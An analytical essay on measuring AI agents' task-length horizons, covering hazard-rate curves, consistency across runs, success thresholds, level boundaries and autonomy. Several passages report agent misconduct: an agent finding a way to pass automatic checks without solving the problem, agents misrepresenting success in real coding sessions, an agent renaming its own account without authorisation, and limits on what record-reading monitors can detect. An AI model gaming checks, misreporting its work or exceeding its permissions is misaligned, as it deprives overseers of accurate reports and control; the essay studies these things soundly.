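The agent in the worked case has a 72% chance of completing an eight-hour task and, on the curve, a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task. If the 40-hour task were equivalent to five eight-hour tasks in a row, with a 72% chance at each, the agent would complete it only about 20% of the time. The difference may arise because agents become less likely to fail once they are well into a task, or because some long tasks are much easier than others. Which explanation is right matters to a manager who can check on a long job only once, because the best time to check is early if most failures happen then.

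Ord's 2025 essay started from the simplest assumption, a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance that the agent fails in the next stretch of a task, measured in human time, given that it has not failed so far. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If the agent's 50% horizon is *h* hours, its success rate halves with each additional *h* hours of task length, so *S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*). The 50% horizon is therefore a half-life, like that of a radioactive element.

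We would expect a constant hazard if a long task were a chain of subtasks, any of which could ruin the whole, and the agent seldom recovered from a mistake. Ord found that the resulting curve fitted the 2025 data roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. The two curves give quite different predictions for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 40-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours, compared with four hours in the table, and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes, compared with one minute. Its chance of completing a 160-hour task would be 6%, compared with 30% on METR's curve with β = 0.6.

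People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. The professionals in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on fewer than 1% of their attempts at twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes.

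Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

Here *s* sets the time scale, and κ determines whether the hazard stays constant (κ = 1), rises (κ > 1) or falls (κ < 1) during a task. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to drop the constant hazard and conclude, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that agents' hazards decline during a task.

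If so, the half-life model is too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones. But the data don't show which curve to use instead. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. The two curves are nearly the same at moderate success rates, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton calculates that telling such curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

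A deeper problem with reading hazards off these curves is that they average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's hazard is constant on every task. Its average success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The hazard appears high in the first hour and very low between hours ten and twenty, because nearly all the successes at ten hours or more are on easy tasks.

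Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) that whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks can produce METR's curve exactly, whether the hazard stays constant, falls or rises during each task. More data of the same kind would not show which of these is happening. β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In the worked case the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, so that curve is compatible with constant, falling or rising hazards.

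Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard is constant, falling or rising. Suppose an agent tries every task twice, and the two-run horizon is the task length at which both runs succeed half the time. If the hazard on each task is constant, succeeding twice at a 20-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a 40-hour task with the same hazard. The two-run horizon would then be half the ordinary one, or 20 hours in the worked case. A falling hazard would make it shorter than 20 hours, and a rising one would make it longer.

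Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with a clearly falling hazard. For the five leading models on TH1.0, the hazard appeared to rise. The evidence from TH1.1 is weaker. With runs launched at different times, the hazard appeared to rise for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test, but for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks with timed human attempts.

The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The data can't confirm either assumption. A positive result is also ambiguous, because agents might make more mistakes as a task goes on, or longer tasks might be harder from the start. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths.

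*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closer to such a test, using artificial tasks that can have any number of steps. In one task, the agent follows a chain of links and sees each link only after inspecting the one before. The open model Qwen2.5-72B completed every four-step chain but only 13% of sixteen-step chains. Across long runs by nine models, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 44% in the last third.

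This looks like a rising hazard, but part of the drop probably comes from runs that had already gone wrong, since agents rarely recovered from an error. Most of the models were also old or small, and current ones may well recover more often. For now, the manager has no good evidence on whether to check early or late.

### Failing half the runs or half the tasks

Suppose the charity has ten monthly jobs, all of a length at which two agents each succeed half the time. The agents have the same 50% horizon, but one might fail half its runs at every job, while the other might always complete the same five jobs and always fail the other five.

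The second agent is far easier to manage. After a month's trial, the manager can leave five jobs to it and keep the other five. If the first agent does a job well in January, the manager still can't predict whether it will do so in February, and any given job has only a 6% chance of going well four months in a row. The first agent's one advantage is that retrying a failed job may work.

On METR's suite, real agents are closer to the second type. Nguyen and Fithian found 83% agreement between repeated runs, but this figure overstates the agents' consistency because it includes many tasks so easy or so hard that agreement is expected. However, in METR's tests GPT-5 was also consistent on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

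Because of this consistency, requiring repeated success shortens the horizon surprisingly little. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose result Zhao reports, found that on METR's data the 50% horizon for four successes in a row is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. For a 40-hour horizon, that would be about 17 hours. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent, an agent would need an 84% success rate to have an even chance of four successes in a row, which would cut the horizon in the worked case from 40 hours to two and a half.

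So one agent could have a horizon of 17 hours by the four-in-a-row standard and four hours by the 80% standard, and people might describe either as its "reliable" horizon. The 17-hour figure is the task length at which the agent dependably completes half the tasks, which should matter more to a manager with recurring jobs. The four-hour figure is the length at which the agent is likely to complete a task nobody has tried it on, which should matter more to a manager with a stream of new jobs.

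METR's repeated runs also use identical instructions and settings, which few recurring jobs have. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested agents on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. According to its summary, *New Paper*, it ran each task five times with the instructions reworded, and also introduced faults in the agents' tools. Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but reliability only modestly. Princeton's online tracker for the project shows a large gap between how often agents solve a task at least once in several attempts and how often they solve it every time. A customer-service agent may therefore behave more like the charity's first agent than METR's figures suggest.

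### Is 50% good enough for a level?

METR chose a 50% success rate because the horizon is easiest to estimate there. The curve is steepest at that point, so an error in the success rate has the least effect on the horizon. In the worked case, an error of one percentage point changes the 50% horizon by about 7%, the 80% horizon by about 11%, and the 99% horizon by a factor of more than three. When METR tried a range of other reasonable curves on Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

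A stricter standard might not change the ranking of agents. METR found that curves of success rate against task length predicted new results better when all models shared one slope than when each had its own. If the slope is the same, the agent with the longest 50% horizon also has the longest horizon at every other success rate, and ranking by the 50% horizon is the least noisy.

People fail in about half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks, though often for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Requiring an agent to succeed 99% of the time would be odd when professionals succeed at the same work only 50% of the time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes replacing the fixed success rate with a comparison to people, defining an agent's horizon as the longest task length at which it is more reliable than they are.

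That definition of a level is appealing, but its results are very unstable. A related post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, has a figure in its title equal to more than 800,000 years. According to the same post, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks.

The practical case for 50% is that half-reliable work can be valuable if it is quick to check. Suppose the charity's manager has the agent from the worked case prepare and send the year's tax receipts to donors, a two-hour job for a person. The agent has an 86% chance of doing it correctly. If the manager can spot any error in ten minutes before the receipts go out, delegating the job saves about an hour and a half on average, even if the manager must redo the whole job whenever the agent fails.

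Now suppose nobody checks, and a batch of wrong receipts costs the charity 100 hours of corrections and apologies. The agent saves two hours 86% of the time and loses 100 hours 14% of the time, which is an average loss of more than 12 hours. In general, let *V* be the time that a good run saves and *L* the time that an unnoticed bad run costs. Unchecked delegation pays only if *p* · *V* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *L*, or:

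*p* > *L* / (*L* + *V*)

For the receipts, *p* must exceed 98%. METR likewise says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating when mistakes matter a great deal and are hard to spot. The 50% horizon doesn't help much in deciding whether an agent can do such work, and a 98% horizon read from the curve isn't trustworthy.

Checking can also take longer as agents improve. METR warns that an agent needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. A longer horizon could therefore save less labour than it appears to.

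A 50% success rate would be much less of a problem if agents could tell in advance which jobs they would fail and hand those back. Princeton's tracker measures two parts of this ability separately. Agents have become better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches their success rate more closely, but they have made little progress at telling the jobs they will complete from the ones they will not. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its jobs and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which jobs to give it.

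The 50% horizon is therefore a sound basis for ranking agents but a poor one for defining a level whose name implies that people can stop checking the agent's work. METR's method can support the claim that an agent "completes half of its week-long software tasks", but the label "week-long autonomous worker" suggests a success rate that nobody has measured at that length.

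## Should level boundaries fall at a work-day, a work-week or a work-month?

A work-day, a work-week and a work-month (8, 40 and 167 working hours) are familiar lengths, but there is little evidence that an agent needs a new kind of ability at any of them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will write software they used to buy, uses the same figures and counts a work-year as 2,000 hours, with a work-month as one twelfth of that. Kwa and colleagues also count a month as 167 hours.

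### How long each level would last

The number of doublings between two lengths is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Going from 8 to 40 hours is a fivefold increase, which takes 2.3 doublings, and going from 40 to 167 hours takes 2.1. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives how long leading models would spend in each level. The middle column of times uses Malo and colleagues' own estimate that leading agents' horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023.

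| Level | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 129 days | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day to week (8–40 hours) | 2.3 | 8.4 months | 9.8 months | 16 months |
| Week to month (40–167 hours) | 2.1 | 7.4 months | 8.7 months | 14 months |
| Month to year (167–2,000 hours) | 3.6 | 13 months | 15 months | 25 months |

If leading models had a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, they would reach a work-month around July 2027 at the fastest of these rates and in early 2028 at the slowest. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from earlier data and expected this to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

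A company that reviews its rules for agents once a year could therefore miss a whole level between reviews. The lifetimes are also uncertain. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which would shorten the day-to-week level from about eight months to under seven.

### Does the work change at these lengths?

For people, the demands of a task often change as its length grows from a day to a week to a month. Someone whose task takes more than a day has to pick it up again the next morning. Over a week, they will probably get feedback from whoever asked for the work. A month-long project usually involves other people, and its original goal may no longer make sense by the end. If agents faced these demands at the same task lengths, boundaries at a day, a week and a month would mark real differences in ability.

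An agent's nearest equivalent to an overnight break comes when it fills its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the surrounding software has to summarise or drop earlier material. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* describes a ten-day project in which an agent reproduced a published machine-learning result while a person checked in once a day. The agent went through 47 context resets, nearly five a day, and resumed from written files each time.

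The task length at which this first happens depends on the model and its software, and developers keep changing both. *The Horizon Gap* makes a similar distinction between the length of a task and the amount of text a model can take in, since software that summarises aggressively can let a model with a short context window complete a long task. There is no reason for the change to happen at eight hours of human work.

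Feedback is harder to assess because METR's tasks include no manager who answers questions or changes the instructions. In the ten-day project, the agent referred 25 matters to the human, nine of which it had no authority to decide. A separate session of the model also reviewed the work 30 times and found seven critical problems. One was a way to pass the project's automatic checks without solving the problem. This was only one project, but the agent evidently needed feedback long before a week had passed.

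The need for coordination is a more plausible reason for a break at a month. METR acknowledges that all its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work requires collaboration. But a task can take a person weeks without requiring collaboration. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a programming benchmark on which agents completed some weeks-long tasks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase. In that task, the original program already defined what the new one should do.

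The best argument for a boundary at a month is that the longer a project runs, the more likely it is that someone should reconsider its goal, and agents may well be weak at this. Newsroom America reports that training by trial and error is harder when success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. In the ten-day project, the agent's test environment was redesigned four times, but the goal of reproducing the published result stayed the same.

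Even so, a goal can be wrong from the first hour. The charity's manager might learn, just after the agent starts, that the donor records belong in a different database. Testing whether an agent notices that its goal is wrong would be more informative than giving it a month-long task in which the goal never changes.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting no minimum length. They call a task long-horizon if its outcome depends on retaining information, tracking dependencies or recovering from problems across repeated interactions. The run in which an agent renamed its own account qualified as long-horizon after 22 minutes.

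If software work has a natural boundary, it may be where tasks change from steps into projects, which happens well below a work-day. Kwa and colleagues put the shortest tasks that could be economically useful projects in their own right at around one hour. People delegating shorter tasks are mostly delegating steps, and eight-hour tasks are already valuable projects.

Researchers could also look for a break directly. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes comparing agents' results on long tasks with their results on matched short ones. If an agent completes each of five one-day stages 90% of the time when it starts them fresh, it should complete all five in a row 59% of the time, assuming the stages are independent. If it completes all five only 40% of the time, the shortfall of 19 percentage points comes from doing them as one long task. A natural break would be a length at which this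 shortfall suddenly grew.

### Equal ratios and equal steps

The day-to-week and week-to-month levels each multiply human time by four or five, but that doesn't make them equally hard to cross. A flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found below 30 minutes would make either level quick to cross, and nobody has enough long tasks to know whether one exists between 8 and 167 hours.

*Benchmarking the Residual* points out that two tasks that take a human the same time can differ in how much their steps depend on one another, how well a program can check the result, and how hard each step is for the agent. A suite whose week-long tasks were mostly reimplementations would probably make the gap between day-long and week-long tasks look small.

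Equal ratios between boundaries make more sense if the levels are meant to measure how much work comes within reach. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the growth of METR's horizon to estimate how fast AI could take over AI research. It assumes that the lengths of research tasks have a Pareto tail, meaning that each time the length doubles, the number of tasks longer than it falls by the same proportion.

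If the number of tasks longer than a given length halves each time that length doubles, an agent whose horizon grows from 8 to 40 hours becomes able to do four-fifths of the tasks longer than a work-day. Growing from 40 to 167 hours adds about three-quarters of the rest. The two levels then add nearly equal shares of the remaining tasks, which matters to employers. But this distribution, a Pareto tail, has the same shape at every length, so the argument gives no reason to put a boundary at 40 hours instead of 30 or 60.

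### Could the horizon become unlimited?

A person who can run a two-year project can usually run a three-year one, because they have already learned to plan, keep records and recover from setbacks. If the same is true of AI, each doubling beyond some length should be easier than the one before. METR sees a good argument that horizon growth must become faster than exponential at some point, because AGI would have an infinite horizon and steady doubling never reaches infinity.

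Suppose the horizon starts at 40 hours, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months in total. Leading models would pass through the week-to-month level in seven months and the month-to-year level in another nine. They would pass every possible longer boundary in the 20 months after that.

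An agent that can recover from its errors for a month may not be able to do so for a decade. If it has a constant 1% chance per week of making a mistake it never repairs, its 50% horizon is 69 weeks, because 0.99 to the power of 69 is about one half. Cutting the risk to 0.1% lengthens the horizon to about 13 years. The horizon is unlimited only if the weekly risk falls towards zero as the project continues, which requires the agent to become nearly certain to catch whatever goes wrong.

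The data so far do not suggest that the horizon will reach infinity at a definite date, as a hyperbolic trend would. METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a hyperbolic one for models released between 2019 and March 2025. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, another forum user noted that the faster-than-exponential curve in the forecast *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour.

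Growth has sped up since 2024, though, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* showed that the data do not settle which curve is right. The choice of curve affects forecasts. METR notes that in one model, changing how quickly successive doublings become easier can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

Horizons grow faster when they are defined by comparing agents with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates that a horizon defined this way doubles every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The comparison also produced the horizon of 444 billion minutes. One reader of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* suspected that this was partly because the model did surprisingly poorly on some short tasks. Such failures can push the point where the agent's curve meets the human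 one far beyond the length of any task tested.

If task-duration horizons grow at an ever-faster rate, separate levels for a month, a year and a decade would soon be useless. An open-ended top level of "more than a month" would work whether or not this happens, until there is better evidence.

### The cost of timing week-long and month-long tasks

A work-month boundary also requires month-long tasks with known human completion times. At METR's usual four attempts per task, timing one month-long task of 167 hours would take 668 hours of professional work. The 2,529 hours of human attempts behind METR's 2025 paper would cover only 15 month-long attempts, one short of the number needed for four tasks.

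Many of those attempts would fail. Tadepalli reports that people succeeded in 61% of attempts at HCAST, and that only 110 of its 189 tasks had at least one successful attempt. At a 20% success rate, roughly what METR's professionals achieved on twelve-hour tasks, all four attempts would fail on 41% of tasks, so those tasks would have no completion time to record. Failure would presumably be more common on month-long tasks.

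Researchers skip human timings even for tasks much shorter than a month. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents research a topic and produce a document. Its creators estimated about three hours per task from the editing history of their own example documents. They did not pay a person to attempt each task once, which would have cost $4,950 at $15 an hour. At the same wage, one attempt at each of 110 month-long tasks would cost about $276,000, and experienced programmers charge far more.

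According to Tadepalli, none of the measured human times in TH1.1 is above 18.5 hours, so no timed task was as long as a work-week. Malo and colleagues exclude models with horizons above 16 hours from their trend because METR considers those figures unreliable, so their work-week, work-month and work-year marks lie beyond the data they use.

Most developers of long tasks use estimates from experts or language models instead. Errors in these estimates can make horizons too long as well as less precise. METR calculated in March 2026 that correcting for errors in task lengths might reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. If the same correction applied to a 40-hour horizon, the corrected horizon would be about 28 hours, and possibly as little as 16.

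Splitting a long task into parts and timing different people on each is cheaper, but it changes the task. Suppose a 40-hour job includes four hours of getting to know the project. If five people each do a fifth of the remaining work, each spends four hours learning the project and 7.2 hours on the work, for a total of 56 hours. That total also leaves out the effort of fitting the five parts together. If the parts fit together without effort, METR would not count the job as a 40-hour task.

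### Placing a model that straddles a boundary

METR's intervals have typically extended about a factor of two on either side of the estimate, which makes them two doublings wide. The day-to-week level, from 8 to 40 hours, is only 2.3 doublings wide, so such an interval fits inside it only if the estimate is between 16 and 20 hours. Leading models would cross that range in about five weeks at the recent pace. For the week-to-month level, the estimate would have to be between 80 and 83.5 hours, a range they would cross in a week.

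Most models will therefore belong to at least two levels at once. Claude Opus 4.6's METR interval is 3.6 doublings wide, which is wider than either level, and it overlaps three levels. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, has a narrower interval. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's published figures, lists that model at about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

A model's level can change with the task suite used to measure it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a different machine-learning benchmark, with human times estimated by language models. It estimates GPT-5's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval wholly within the day-to-week level. METR's TH1.1 estimate for GPT-5 was 3 hours 34 minutes, which is less than a work-day.

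| Model and suite | Estimate | 95% interval | Level by lower end | Level by estimate | Level by upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, METR | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 | Under a day | Under a day | Day to week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR | 12 hours | 5.3–66 | Under a day | Day to week | Week to month |
| GPT-5, WeirdML | 14.5 hours | 8.6–24.1 | Day to week | Day to week | Day to week |
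| Claude Opus 4.6, WeirdML | 37.7 hours | 21.6–62.4 | Day to week | Day to week | Week to month |

Which rule to use depends on which mistake is worse. If people will rely on the agent because of its level, the level should be based on the lower end, so that an agent with a lucky result doesn't get work it can't do. If the level triggers protection against misuse or theft, the upper end is safer, because the worse mistake is treating a dangerous model as a weaker one. A company could reasonably put Claude Opus 4.6 in the lowest level for delegation and the week-to-month level for security.

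The estimate is the natural choice for a public ranking, but a level based on it can change whenever METR revises its tasks. One remedy is to keep a model at its current level until a new interval lies entirely on the other side of the boundary. Another is to publish the probability that the model belongs at each level. Treating each side of Claude Opus 4.6's METR interval as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a 17% chance that its horizon is under a work-day, 75% that it is between a work-day and a work-week, and 8% that it is longer. These probabilities cover only the uncertainty in METR's own interval, so they would not have predicted the WeirdML result.

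### Boundaries tied to a decision

Level boundaries at a work-day, work-week or work-month can mislead a supervisor who matches them to a schedule, because an agent checked once a day may do much more than a day of human work between checks. An agent that works three times as fast as a person can do 42 hours of human work, about a work-week, between six in the evening and eight the next morning. At the speed of the charity's agent, which did an eight-hour job in 50 minutes, it could do 134 hours in the same period, which is most of a work-month.

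The required success rate moves the boundary further. Suppose the manager gives the slower of these agents one connected 42-hour task and wants an 80% chance of finding it done. If the agent's success rate falls as gradually with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's, its 50% horizon must be about ten times the length of the task, or 420 hours. If the manager checked every two hours instead, a 50% horizon of about 60 hours would be enough, because the agent would do only six hours of human work between checks.

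*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* ties seven levels to durations, from a single tool call lasting seconds to the overall goal at a week. Each level has its own file of notes and someone or something responsible for it, with the human responsible for the top two. The durations are measured on the agent's clock, so the human can use them to decide how often to check the work, which a horizon measured in human time would not allow.

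For safeguards, what matters is how long they take to prepare. Let *D* be the horizon at which an agent becomes dangerous without them, *L* the time needed to build them, and *d* the doubling time. Preparation should begin at a horizon of:

*B* = *D* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

If the danger begins at a horizon of one work-month and the safeguards take six months, preparation should start when the horizon reaches 53 hours if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 92 hours if they double every seven. Allowing for a twofold measurement error halves both figures. Anthropic's 2–8 hour checkpoint served a similar purpose.

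Such boundaries fit the decision better, but they are harder for companies to share. Two companies with different safeguards would start preparing at different task lengths, and both would need to recalculate whenever the doubling time changed. A work-week stays at 40 hours, so it is a better unit for comparing published results.

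## Does a longer horizon mean more independence?

Wherever the boundaries between levels fall, a name such as "autonomous worker" makes a claim that hours alone do not. The reasoning behind it usually runs like this:

1. An agent with a long horizon completes long tasks without help.
2. Completing long tasks without help takes the same abilities as working independently.
3. An agent with those abilities can work independently.

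Whether a long horizon shows that an agent can work independently depends largely on what "can" means. It might mean that the agent has the ability, that people allow it, or that they would be right to allow it.

### The user's role at five levels

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set an agent's independence separately from its capability. They illustrate their five levels with a single request for a research report on generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and working environment stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

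| User's role | How the agent works on the report | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises documents and completes code while the user plans and does the research | The user directs everything, and the agent acts only when called on |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then reads papers while the user analyses the data | The user can take over any part at any time |
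| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, but asks which topics to pursue and whether its references are reliable | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Does the work and contacts the user only about passwords, consequential actions or problems it cannot solve | The user approves or rejects |
| 5. Observer | Turns the request into a finished report by itself | The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch |

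The levels differ most visibly when the agent meets an obstacle. For example, when an article is behind a paywall, a level 2 agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. A level 4 agent asks for the user's login details and skips anything it still cannot open. A level 5 agent keeps trying solutions until one works, or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle.

Feng and colleagues do not treat the higher levels as better. They recommend level 1 for expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. One exception is a closed environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. METR's tests are close to such an environment. No user takes part in them, so METR in effect runs every agent at level 5. A horizon therefore describes how well an agent does at level 5, on tasks suited to working without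 a user.

Design and capability are harder to separate in measurement. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without a user, then adding approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. But an agent that never consults anyone might fail the first round because the tasks are too hard for it, and would then get a lower level than its design implies. The test therefore measures a mixture of design and capability. Still, developers can give the same agent more or less freedom, so knowing its capability is not enough to know how independently it works.

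### A backup program and a supervised expert

Suppose the charity has a short program that copies the donor database to a spare drive every night and has run for eight months without anyone checking it. The program follows fixed instructions and could not complete any of METR's tasks, yet it has run unattended for far longer than the 14 hours the manager left the agent alone. Feng and colleagues give a similar example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which works in the background of an application without supervision. They call it highly autonomous even though it can do very little.

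Now suppose the charity's trustees require a person to approve every action an agent takes on donor records. The agent has a 40-hour programming horizon, but it took 140 steps over 50 minutes to move the database, so it would stop for approval about every 20 seconds of working time. If each approval took half a minute, the manager would spend 70 minutes on them. That is still much better than paying a freelancer for eight hours, but the agent now has almost no independence. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an essay on overseeing AI systems, points out that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions that can both be high, as they are in this arrangement.

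Someone who accepts the original argument can answer both examples. Nobody needs to watch the backup program because its job never calls for judgement, and the supervised agent could do the whole job alone if the trustees let it. These answers are fair, but they change the subject. The examples concern granted independence, which is what people allow an agent to do without approval or checking. A level's name is more useful if it refers to justified independence, which is what people would be right to allow. The remaining question is whether a long horizon is enough to justify that independence.

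A capable agent can still do harm when it needs a user's approval to act. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user to click "approve" first. The two agents are at different autonomy levels, but they pose similar risks if the user approves without checking. This is a good reason for safety policies to use capability thresholds even when companies plan to supervise their agents closely.

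### What METR observes and what it provides

The first step of the argument is largely true, since nobody helps the agent with the task itself. But METR prepares the instructions, the files and the scoring program, and it often has to restart runs because the testing software has broken or a task needs repair. A manager who hands over a real job has to arrange all of this or do without it.

The second step is much weaker, because "autonomous" implies several abilities that a person can complete a METR-style task without using.

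| What "autonomous" implies | How a horizon test treats it |
|---|---|
| Choosing subgoals | METR observes this, within a goal that it has set |
| Noticing its own errors | METR observes this only through the final result |
| Knowing when to ask | METR does not test this, because nobody is there to answer |
| Staying within limits | METR provides most of the limits and checks for cheating on the score |
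| Needing no one to check the result | METR provides the check |

Choosing subgoals is the ability that a horizon test covers best. METR gives the agent a goal but no plan, so on a long task the agent must decide what order to work in and which tools to use. Poor planning or tool choice caused 4 of the 31 GPT-4 failures that Kwa and colleagues reviewed and 6 of the 32 o1 failures, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

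The evidence on noticing errors is more mixed. An agent that never noticed its errors could hardly complete METR's longer tasks, but the score does not measure how many errors an agent missed in the runs it failed. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it. In 31% of the 95 runs, something flagged a problem, but the response never removed the error.

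Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which excluded any that an agent rescued in time, so these figures do not show how often agents overlook their errors in general. But a manager relying on an agent to correct itself should know that it may have the evidence it needs and still continue without fixing the error.

METR's scoring also leaves out what the agent reports at the end. Suppose one agent reports that it could not get the yearly totals to match, and another reports that everything is finished when the totals are wrong. Both score zero. The charity would lose a morning to the first failure, but might not notice the second until a donor complains. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents misrepresenting success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

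METR's tasks don't test whether an agent knows when to ask a question, because they involve no conversation with a person. Suppose the donor spreadsheets list an M. Hassan and a Mariam Hassan at the same address. A freelancer would ask whether they are one donor or two. METR tries to write instructions that leave no such questions open, and an agent that asked one anyway would get no reply and would fail if it then refused to guess. Feng and colleagues list knowing when to ask as an unsolved problem at both level 3, where the agent must judge when advice would help, and level 4, where it must recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

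Wang and colleagues distinguish completing a task, completing it using only authorised actions, and ending safely by declining to continue or referring the matter to someone else. A horizon test mostly counts the first. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" was not authorised to change the user directory. If the trick had produced the repository's location and the agent had then started the server, it would have completed the task while breaking that limit. METR would catch an agent that exploited the scoring program, but agents can take forbidden actions in other ways.

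Companies test this ability separately. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. So even a test designed to measure how agents respond to limits can be inaccurate, although in this case it made the models look worse than they were.

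Managers probably care most about the last item, not needing anyone to check the work. METR can score a task automatically because someone defined the correct result beforehand. The charity can check the agent's work only against its yearly totals, which would match even if the agent had credited one donor's gifts to another.

Li and colleagues argue that some checks need information from outside the system's own record. For example, a reference in a bibliography reads the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so someone with only the bibliography cannot tell whether it does. They prove more generally that if two runs leave identical records but only one kept to its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly, and adding more such monitors does not help.

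This is a weaker objection to independent agents than it may sound. An agent could look the paper up itself, and Li and colleagues accept that people can automate routine checks. The proof also rules out only a monitor that is right about every possible run, and one that is right about nearly all of them may be good enough. Their stronger claim is that people or institutions must decide what an agent's goal is and when to change it, however well the agent works. A longer horizon has no bearing on who should make those decisions.

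### Why a long horizon still counts

There is still a good deal of truth in the original argument. A long task requires more decisions than a short one, and in METR's tests the agent makes all of them. An agent cannot reach a long horizon by completing many easy, unrelated steps, because METR requires the parts of a task to depend on one another.

In a simple model, a task is a series of equal steps, the agent has the same chance of getting through each one, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. To complete a ten-step task half the time, the agent needs a 0.5^(1/10), or 93%, chance of getting through each step. For a hundred-step task, it needs a 0.5^(1/100), or 99.3%, chance. Going from ten steps to a hundred therefore means cutting uncorrected errors from about 7% of steps to about 0.7%. Real tasks are less regular, but on tasks that resemble this model, an agent could not have a much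 longer horizon without a lower rate of uncorrected errors.

Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in horizons to agents adapting better to their mistakes, which is one thing people mean by "autonomous". An agent that tries something else when a command fails needs less supervision than one that repeats the command until someone intervenes.

Capability can also justify less frequent checking. Li and colleagues divide an agent's work into units, such as one round of editing and testing a program. Suppose the agent gets each unit right with a probability of at least *p*, provided everything before it was right, and a supervisor wants a chance of at least τ that all the work since the last check is correct. Their formula for the longest gap between checks, in units, is:

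*L*\* = ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down

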